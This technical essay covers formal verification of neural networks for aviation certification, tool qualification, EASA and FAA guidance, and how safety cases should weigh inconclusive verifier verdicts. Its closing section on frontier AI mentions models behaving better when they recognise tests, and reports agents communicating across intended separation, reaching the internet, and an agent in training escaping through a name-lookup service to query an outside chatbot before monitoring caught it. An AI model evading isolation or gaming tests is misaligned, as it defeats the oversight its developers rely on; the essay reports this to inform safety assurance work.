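One solution would be to prove that the compiler always preserves a program's meaning. In 2017, Moy saw no reasonable way to do this, although the C compiler CompCert already had a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps. For SPARK, he describes a method based on integration tests, which run many functions together and which developers have to perform anyway.

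The developer first compiles the program with its contracts included as run-time checks, then runs the integration tests. The contracts hold for the source code, so a violation would indicate that the compiler had mistranslated something. The developer then compiles the program without the contracts, repeats the tests and compares the outputs, because including the contracts might change how the compiler translates the rest of the program.

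This is good evidence but not a proof, since a compiler error might affect only inputs that the tests never use. Brown and colleagues say that testing will remain mandatory and the primary means of verifying object code. Even where proof replaces unit tests, some of the evidence still comes from running the program.

Adoption of DO-333 was slow at first. Moy wrote that five years after its release, no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and he blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, produced under a contract that Boeing and Rockwell Collins received in 2012, was meant to help. It applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée, to a two-channel flight guidance system.

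### Three criteria and five qualification levels

A developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C sorts such tools by three criteria and assigns each one a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-330 lists the objectives for each level.

| Criterion | Example | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
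| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the developer uses its result to reduce a step other than the one it automates | Source-code verifier whose proofs also replace tests of object code | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and its result counts only for the step it automates | Checker for coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

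Which criterion applies to a verifier therefore depends on how the developer uses its proofs. If they serve only as the source code analysis that DO-178C already requires, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also uses them to skip tests of the compiled program, criterion 2 is the natural reading. The choice between the two criteria matters only for software at levels A and B.

At TQL-5, the developer states what the tool must do in the project and tests that it does so. The developer does not need evidence of how the tool's makers built it, which makes this level practical for research software and commercial products. TQL-4 also requires the developer to have requirements for the tool itself and to verify the tool against them. At TQL-1, the tool receives much the same scrutiny as level A software.

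Criteria 2 and 3 concern errors that a tool fails to detect. A verifier that returns "unknown" has not reported that anything is free of error, so incompleteness does not prevent qualification. But the tool, and any script that collects its results, must never report a timeout or crash as "proved". This deserves careful testing, because solver failures have produced wrong verdicts in VNN-COMP.

### A sound method in a faulty tool

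DO-333 addresses whether the method is sound, and DO-330 addresses whether the tool works as required. A verifier can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Linear bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic, and a mathematician could have proved this without discovering the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. To catch such faults in qualification tests, a developer should list the layer types, activation functions and settings the project uses, and test the tool on false properties for each.

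SobolBox has the opposite problem. It could pass every test of whether it searches as designed and still fail DO-333.

Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool and a particular use. Developers of neural network verifiers often release new versions, and the aircraft software developer would have to assess each one before relying on it.

### NASA's trial qualifications

Formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA funded two studies between 2014 and 2016 to find out whether it was feasible. Both simulated the process, and no authority qualified a tool as a result.

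NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a project that Rockwell Collins led with help from the University of Iowa. The team prepared a trial qualification of Kind 2, a model checker developed at Iowa, and published the documents for others to use. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer et al., 2017) describes obstacles to qualifying existing tools and proposes ways to deal with them.

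They also investigated an alternative in which the model checker produces proof certificates and the developer qualifies only the program that checks them. If this proof checker examines every proof, it verifies the model checker's output, so the model checker no longer needs qualification. The proof checker still needs it because the developer relies on its answer.

The same arrangement would suit neural network verifiers. A developer who chose the APTP checker would also have to qualify Gurobi, which it relies on, or find a way to check Gurobi's answers. The Imandra checker is slower but does not need such a solver.

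Kestrel Technology led the second study, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. In *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues first assess theoretical soundness issues that could affect qualification for three categories of tool. They then simulate the qualification of two tool sets, which NASA identifies as Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, a static analysis engine. Finally, they look for ways to reduce risk when developers chain several formal tools together.

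Neural network verification commonly uses a chain of tools. One program exports the network, another writes the specification, a verifier reads both, and a solver may do part of the work. Each can be correct while the chain gives a misleading result. Suppose a network takes brightness values from 0 to 255, but the program that writes the specification uses a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.012, meant to allow changes of up to three grey levels, then allows only about a hundredth of one level. The verifier correctly returns "proved", but the region contains no digital image other than the original. Qualifying each tool separately would not reveal this mistake, but running the whole chain on a case with a known counterexample two grey levels away would.

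### Why networks do not fit DO-178C

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and that every piece of code can be traced to one. But a network's behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) adds that structural coverage loses its value because nearly every part of a network takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

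Tests can satisfy even a stricter measure of coverage and still miss an obvious fault in a tiny network. Suppose a programmer writes the example network f with an if-statement for each of its three ReLU units. At x = −2 all three units are inactive, and at x = 2 all three are active, so these two tests exercise both branches of every if-statement. The output is 0 both times, so neither test reveals that f reaches 1 at x = 0, which would violate a requirement that f stay below 0.9.

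An "unknown" verdict is therefore a bigger problem for a network than for ordinary software. Developers of ordinary software can return to testing and use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough, but coverage gives almost no information for a network. Developers can do without coverage only if they show that the requirements are complete, which is hard without a reference such as the ACAS Xu lookup tables.

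### ForMuLA and an estimator for bearings

In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how proofs could support certification of neural networks. They published their report in April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly affect a flight.

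*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists three kinds of property that the project examined: stability, robustness and monotonicity. A monotonicity property for a bearing-life estimator might require that the predicted life never rises when a measured sign of wear increases. This check is useful because engineers can justify it from the physics without knowing the correct prediction for any particular bearing.

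Cofer uses "stability" and "robustness" differently from most verification researchers. "Stability" means that small changes to inputs around the training data do not cause large changes in the output, which is close to what researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" refers to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the developers designed the system. A verifier's certificate of "robustness" may therefore support an aviation objective for stability.

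According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the demonstration provided concrete evidence that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The statistical techniques also helped to assess data quality. EASA's summary names scalability as the main unsolved problem and calls for more research on models with many inputs. It does not give the number of properties proved or left undecided.

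Cofer and his colleagues got more clearly mixed results in a separate study, which used Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the other aircraft. But Marabou also showed that the network unintentionally failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

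In a related flight demonstration, Collins used run-time assurance to guard against such failures. The system predicts where the network's plan and a backup plan would take the aircraft, assesses both, and selects one. This kind of guard can protect against cases the verifier left undecided as well as known violations, but the backup and the program that chooses between the plans need their own evidence.

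ForMuLA's results went into a larger EASA research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA, MLEAP's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. The paper is not binding and does not yet count as detailed guidance, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing certification conditions for a particular project.

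The central idea is learning assurance, which extends the discipline of DO-178C to data and training. Among the objectives Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers have to show how well a network performs on independent data and give quantified bounds on its performance outside the training set. The region-by-region method that Clavière presents could supply such a bound for networks with a few inputs.

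Another objective requires developers to document every transformation between the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft, and to show that none of them degrades the network's behaviour. This objective corresponds to property preservation in DO-333 and covers the rounding differences that can invalidate a proof.

Developers who want credit for how they trained a network must qualify the training software. However, EASA prefers them to rely on that software as little as possible and focus on the finished network. Certified training fits this preference because its guarantee comes from verifying the finished network.

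Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks as an acceptable way to meet its objectives. EASA does not yet accept it, or any other method, as sufficient for the most critical uses. At first, EASA will consider only networks trained offline on labelled data, and it will exclude network components at level A or B.

EASA has since proposed formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which sets out proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

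EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Networks trained by reinforcement learning often control a system over many steps, so a proof about a single output would cover only part of what must be verified.

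In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also applied the familiar principle of tool qualification to tools that contain AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but otherwise the qualification effort should match the risk. By this reasoning, a developer could use an unqualified AI system to search for proofs, as long as a qualified checker examined every certificate.

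### The FAA's first case

The FAA has begun with individual applications instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first example, a small network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It is level D software, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The FAA accepted a method of compliance on this basis.

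As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the case rested on test results, without any formal proof. That fits Cofer's suggestion that developers could treat level D software as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements. For more critical uses, Cofer proposed starting with small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Developers would have to show that there was no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He thought this could work up to level A, which goes further than regulators and standards committees have since agreed to.

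### ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and SAE International have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. It is meant to fill the gap between the system-level standards and DO-178C without replacing either. Developers would first build and verify the trained model, then implement it as ordinary software or hardware and show that the implementation preserves the model's properties.

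The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that are trained offline by supervised learning and do not change in service, and only for uses up to level C. It would not cover a vision system whose failure during landing could be catastrophic, even if a verifier had proved every property in the system's specification.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page once gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. By then the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE does not appear to have announced the standard's publication by early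 December 2026.

The draft does address formal methods. Part of an episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) covered their use in the standard, with Cofer as one of the two speakers. His 2023 outline of the draft indicates that proofs would fit after training, when developers have to show that the model has no unintended behaviour by examining its generalisation, stability and robustness. Cofer names α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet among the tools that could help, alongside run-time monitors and dense testing.

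According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The FAA wants developers to provide evidence about the finished model, including its sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. This could favour verification, because a robustness proof bounds sensitivity within its input region, provided that the proof holds for the deployed version.

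The limit to level C would also simplify tool qualification if the existing table still applies. Under both criterion 2 and criterion 3, a verifier used for level C software needs only TQL-5, so its makers would not have to document how they developed it. The aircraft developer would still have to justify the method's soundness under DO-333 and test the tool on the kinds of network the project uses.

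## What an unknown verdict is worth as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that the argument must be defensible, and note that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them. A "proved" verdict fits easily into such an argument, but an "unknown" is harder to interpret because a reader could take it as evidence against safety, as no evidence either way or, if a good falsifier searched and found no counterexample, as weak evidence for safety.

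### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the three-unit example network f controls a machine that breaks if the output reaches 1.5. The top claim of the safety case is that the network never breaks the machine. It rests on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| f stays below 1.5 for x from −2 to 2 | The verifier's verdict |
| The network never receives an x outside that range | Sensor tests and a range check in the program |
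| Rounding errors are smaller than the margin | An error calculation for the deployed program |

The argument is the set of reasons why these claims together imply the top one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes two other parts a case can contain. Side claims justify a step in the argument, for example that the machine tolerates every output below 1.5. Defeaters are doubts about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

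If the verifier returns "unknown", the claim about f has no evidence. The other two claims are unaffected, but the top claim does not follow from them alone.

### Four positions on an inconclusive proof

An assessor can count every undecided property as violated. It is reasonable to expect a proof from developers, since they are asking for permission to use the system. The rule also gives them no reason to choose a weak tool or a short time limit. Certified accuracy follows this rule by not counting undecided images as robust. The drawback is that most of the undecided properties may be true. The rule can also push developers towards networks that are easier to verify but less accurate.

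A different assessor might ignore the verdict because it describes the tool's run, not the network. This makes most sense when the run ended for a reason unrelated to the property, such as a layer the tool could not read. It also avoids relying on invented numbers. But if a tool proves nearly every true property of a certain kind, its failure to prove a property of that kind is a warning that the property may be false, and this assessor would miss it.

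Recording an unknown verdict as a defeater keeps the doubt visible without putting a number on it. The developer then has to address the doubt with a longer run, other evidence or a fallback, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. Similarly, in aviation, an undecided property leaves an objective open until the developer meets it in another way. But a list of defeaters does not show how serious each one is.

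Weighing the verdict by probability gives the direction and size of its effect, and shows when each of the other positions is right. But it requires success rates that are hard to measure.

### The odds calculation

Let c be the share of true properties that the tool proves, and f̂ the share of false properties for which its falsifier finds a counterexample. (The hat distinguishes this rate from the network f.) Assume for now that the tool never gives a wrong proof or a false alarm. A true property then ends as "unknown" with probability 1 − c, and a false one with probability 1 − f̂. By Bayes' rule, an "unknown" multiplies the odds that the property is true by

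(1 − c)/(1 − f̂).

The odds are the probability that the property is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose 900 of 1,000 properties are true and c is 0.6. The tool then proves 540 of the true properties and leaves 360 unknown. The table shows how the meaning of "unknown" depends on the falsifier.

| f̂ | True but unknown | False but unknown | Odds multiplied by | Probability of truth after "unknown" |
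|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 360 | 5 | 8 | 98.6% |
| 0.6 | 360 | 40 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 360 | 80 | 0.5 | 81.8% |
| 0 | 360 | 100 | 0.4 | 78.3% |

If the tool refutes false properties at the same rate as it proves true ones (f̂ = c), an "unknown" is not evidence either way, and the assessor can ignore it. An "unknown" is evidence that the property holds if the tool is better at refuting false properties than at proving true ones, and evidence against the property if the tool is worse at it.

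A stronger prover makes an "unknown" more worrying, because it would have proved most true properties. With c = 0.99 and f̂ = 0, an "unknown" lowers the probability that the property is true from 90% to 8.3%, so counting it as violated is nearly correct. With f̂ = 0.95, weakening the prover from c = 0.6 to c = 0.1 raises that probability from 98.6% to 99.4%, although the tool has become less useful. An assessor who gives credit for undecided properties should therefore know which tool failed to decide them.

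The rates also have to match the cause of the verdict. If the tool could not read the network, it would return "unknown" for true and false properties alike, so both rates are zero and the odds stay the same. If the falsifier finished its search and the prover then crashed for an unrelated reason, c is zero but f̂ is not. With f̂ = 0.2, the probability that the property holds then rises from 90% to 91.8%. If the prover ran normally, it falls to 81.8%.

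The starting probability matters just as much. Among the instances that König's slower tools decided, the property was true in 91% on MNIST but only about 3% on CIFAR-10. A starting probability of 3% rises to only about 20%, even with the favourable factor of 8. These shares are rough guides at best, because decided instances may differ from undecided ones.

### Why the falsifier's success rate is hard to know

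To measure f̂, a tester needs properties known to be false by some means other than a falsifier's refutation. Most known false properties come from successful attacks, so a similar attack will succeed on nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted counterexamples that strong attacks had missed, so their set has the opposite bias.

PyRAT's measured f̂ was 100% on one benchmark and zero on another. On the SAT ReLU puzzles in 2025, it found all 50 counterexamples, so each of its 41 undecided properties was true. On SoundnessBench, an earlier version found none of the 186 planted counterexamples in networks it could read, and it also failed to prove 206 instances that had no planted counterexample. At least 186 of these 392 undecided properties (47%) were therefore false.

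The verifier's settings also matter. Zhou and colleagues' results for sigmoid networks imply that α,β-CROWN found 4 of 11 planted counterexamples when it split on inputs and none when it split on units. Their benchmark gives only a lower bound on c, because some of the instances without planted counterexamples may also be false.

An engineer can estimate f̂ by planting counterexamples of several difficulty levels in networks similar to the one in the safety case, but nobody knows how closely these resemble naturally occurring counterexamples. A range is therefore more honest than a single estimate. If plausible values of f̂ run from 0.2 to 0.95, the probability in the example lies between 81.8% and 98.6%. If the system is acceptable at only one end of that range, the developer needs more evidence.

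### The same calculation for "proved"

Let e be the share of false properties that the tool wrongly proves. A "proved" verdict multiplies the odds by c/e. With c = 0.6 and a starting probability of 90%, the results are:

| e | Odds multiplied by | Probability of truth after "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 60 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 12 | 99.1% |

α,β-CROWN wrongly proved about 5% of the planted instances on SoundnessBench when splitting on units. Over all false properties, e should be lower, because the falsifier refutes many of them before the prover starts. If it refutes 95% and the tool wrongly proves 5% of the rest, e is 0.25% and the probability of truth is 99.95%. A good falsifier thus makes proofs more trustworthy too.

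For some networks, the average-pooling bug raised e to 100%. The factor could not exceed 1 for those networks, so a "proved" verdict was no evidence for the property.

Small doubts add up when a claim depends on many properties. If 40 properties each independently have a 98.6% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 58%. For 40 proofs from a tool with e = 0.1%, that chance is 99.3%. A favourable "unknown" may therefore be enough for one minor property but not for a list of critical ones.

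### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater as only a reason to doubt it. A counterexample rebuts a claim, while an "unknown" verdict mainly undercuts it. When c is larger than f̂, an "unknown" also gives some reason to think the claim is false.

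| Defeater | Kind | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed input makes the output 1.6 | Rebutting | Change the network or narrow the claim |
| The verifier ran out of time on part of the range | Undercutting | A longer run, or a fallback for that part |
| The verifier has had bugs in this type of layer | Undercutting | A proof certificate and an independent checker |
| The deployed network rounds its numbers | Undercutting | A margin larger than the rounding errors |

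Eliminative argumentation builds a whole safety case this way. Its users list reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, then try to remove them one by one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, a measure that Goodenough and colleagues proposed for such arguments. It is written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number the developer has resolved. If a network has 40 required properties and five remain undecided, the Baconian probability is 35|40.

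This keeps the undecided properties in view, but the two numbers are not a probability. The five undecided properties could be trivial or catastrophic. A developer can also improve the count without making the system safer. For example, an "unknown" for the property "f is below 0.9" over the whole range from −2 to 2 counts as 0|1. If the developer splits the range into 16 boxes and proves the property on 14 of them, the count becomes 14|16, although the output still exceeds 0.9 near x = 0.

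Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Under their indefeasibility criterion, a belief is justified only if no remaining credible doubt would overturn it. They want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that the top claim must be true if all the claims below it are. The developer must search systematically for defeaters and record how the case answers each one.

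If a defeater remains unresolved, someone has to explicitly accept it as a residual doubt before the case is complete. For an "unknown" verdict, a named person must judge the doubt small enough to tolerate, and the odds calculation can help with that judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into three categories, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tentatively adds a fourth. Each has a counterpart in verification:

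- Deductiveness doubt is about gaps in the logic. The properties may all hold without implying that the system is safe.
- Evidential doubt is about the quality or sufficiency of the evidence. An "unknown" belongs here, as does a proof from a tool with known bugs.
- Interior doubt is about reasoning that is logically valid but does not fit the context of use, such as a proof over the real numbers for a network that rounds.
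- Contextual doubt, the proposed addition, is about outside factors that the developer cannot control, such as a change in the inputs after deployment.

### Arguments with several legs

A safety case can support one claim with several independent lines of argument, called legs. If a proof attempt is inconclusive, a testing leg may still support the claim.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an argument with two legs, statistical testing and verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found cases in which a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered overall confidence.

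A shared specification can produce this effect. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that their specification is right. If it is right, their tests make them 99% sure that the network is safe. If it is wrong, the tests are uninformative and they can be only 50% sure. Their overall confidence that the network is safe is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 96.6%.

They then run a verifier on a property that should be very hard to prove. The verifier would succeed only 10% of the time if the specification were right, but always if a scaling mistake had shrunk the input region to almost nothing. It returns "proved", which raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 5% to 34% and lowers overall confidence to 83%. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to check the specification.

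Shared code weakens an argument in a simpler way. Suppose two verifiers each have c = 0.6 and e = 1%, so one proof multiplies the odds by 60. Two proofs multiply the odds by 3,600 if the tools succeed and fail independently, but by only about 72 if half of each tool's wrong proofs come from a shared library. In that case, the second tool adds very little. Two falsifiers that use the same kind of attack can also miss the same counterexamples.

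Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple and well analysed that it may be perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not. The system fails on a random demand with probability at most p_A × p_B.

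If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. These two figures can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would not be safe, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

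The two probabilities are uncertain, and a shared mistake can make both too low. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both channels rest on the same misread requirement and will fail together, that risk alone is ten times the product of the two probabilities.

A "proved" verdict can support the claim that a network is perfect with respect to one property in one region, but an "unknown" verdict cannot. A developer who gets an "unknown" therefore has to treat the network as channel A, estimate how often it fails, and look for a simpler monitor or fallback to serve as channel B.

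### From local proofs to reliability estimates

A robustness proof covers a small region, whereas a safety case usually needs to know how often a system will fail in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, connect the two by dividing the input space into small cells. The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is

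λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability of a misclassification there. The values Opᵢ make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system.

Each cell must be small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct label. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, where each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, the closest data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they use 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They estimate Opᵢ from the density of the data and λᵢ by running the network on random inputs from the cell. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they set λᵢ to 1, which counts an undecided case as a failure.

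They count a cell as reliable only if the network gives the correct label there, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but useless.

A verifier's verdicts fit into the same sum, since a cell with a correct proof has λᵢ = 0. Suppose such cells account for 99.3% of expected use, and undecided cells for the other 0.7%. Then λ is at most 0.7%, even if the network fails on every input in the undecided cells. The developer can lower this bound by drawing 30,000 test inputs from the undecided cells in proportion to their expected use. If the network classifies all of them correctly, its error rate there is below 0.01% with 95% confidence, which puts λ below 0.7% × 0.01%, or 7 in 10 million. Testing alone would need about 4.3 million inputs for the same bound, because they would have to be drawn from all expected use instead of only the undecided 0.7%.

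The estimate depends on several assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data represent real use, although developers often collect training data that is more balanced than real use. For cells without data, they take the network's most common answer as the correct label, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell would count as reliable there. They also treat errors in different cells as independent, but a verifier bug could invalidate thousands of proofs at once. The grid also cannot extend to images, since 784 inputs with 250 intervals each would give about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells.

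*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of this work, builds safety-case templates around such estimates. It starts from hazards for the whole system and works down to a failure limit for the network. It tries the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

Dong and colleagues argue that yes-or-no verdicts are the wrong way to assess robustness, because "violated" does not show how common the counterexamples are and every practical application accepts some risk. Their argument is convincing when inputs arise by chance, but less so when an attacker can choose them. An estimate of the failure probability is also rarely enough for a safety case on its own. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

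### Selective reporting and repeated attempts

A safety case can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a developer runs the tool with c = 0.6 and f̂ = 0.2 on the 1,000 properties from the earlier example and reports only the 540 proofs. Every reported verdict is correct, but the 460 omitted properties include all 100 false ones. A developer misleads in the same way by shrinking an input region until the proof succeeds and then presenting the smaller region as the original requirement.

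Repeating a failed search adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a falsifier has a 95% chance per run of finding a counterexample for half of all false properties and no chance for the other half. One run then has f̂ = 47.5%, but ten runs raise this only to about 50%. With c = 0.6 and a starting probability of 90%, the property has only an 88% chance of being true after ten failed searches. Treating the runs as independent would give 99.96%.

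Retraining until the verifier returns "proved" raises the risk of a wrong proof, just as trying one tool after another does. If the property is false for all 20 retrained networks and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a wrong proof, the chance of at least one wrong proof is 18%. A reader who sees only the final network and its "proved" verdict would not know about the other 19 attempts.

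Developers can guard against these problems by fixing the properties, regions, tools and time limits before the first run and reporting every result. If they change the plan later, they should record the change and the reason for it.

### What to record for each undecided property

The table shows a possible entry for the property "f is below 1.01" after interval bounds and repeated halving have left one piece undecided.

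| Item | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Region | x from 0 to 0.125, out of −2 to 2 | To see which inputs the doubt affects |
| Expected use | 2% of inputs in service | To judge how often the doubt matters |
| Cause | Time limit | To choose suitable values of c and f̂ |
| Budget | 116 seconds on one processor core | To decide whether a longer run is worthwhile |
| Tool | Version, settings and random seed | To repeat the run and check for later bug reports |
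| Falsifier | 1,000 starting points; highest output 1.00 | To judge how thorough the search was |
| Other attempts | Two runs with a second tool, both unknown | To detect selective reporting |
| Mitigation | A fallback handles this region | To see what limits the harm if the property is false |
| Acceptance | Name, reason and review date | To know who accepted the remaining doubt |

The mitigation needs its own evidence, including evidence that the system recognises the region and switches to the fallback in time. The developer should review the entry whenever someone retrains the network, finds a bug in the tool or changes how people use the system. Dong and colleagues also recommend continuing to estimate the main quantities in their reliability model during operation, because an undecided region that at first contains 2% of inputs might later contain 20%.

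### Frontier AI

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than they could a few years ago. In 2023, Durand and colleagues described formal verifiers as slow and limited to small feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN decided every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, though not all of them were demanding instances. Large language models are far bigger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

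Verification faces two difficulties besides size. A verifier needs a formula h(x) that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable, and nobody has such a formula for a property like "the model never helps someone build a weapon". The inputs are also hard to cover, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments.

Developers therefore rely heavily on tests and attempted attacks, which can refute such a claim but not prove it. In the odds calculation, c is therefore zero, and surviving the tests multiplies the odds of safety by 1/(1 − f̂). Starting from 90%, the probability of safety rises to 99.4% if the tests expose 95% of unsafe models, but only to 91.8% if they expose 20%. If a model recognised the tests and behaved better during them, f̂ would be close to zero.

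*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

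OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a Japanese news article about the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Each review assesses the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

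This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive result should block progress whenever the standard depends on that result. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that September because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. As in a multi-legged argument, a shared weakness can defeat more than one layer. According to 日本時事新聞, in July 2026 OpenAI's models used one internal software-package service both to pass messages between agents that should have been separate and to reach the internet.

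In September, an agent in training got out through a flaw in a different service, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.
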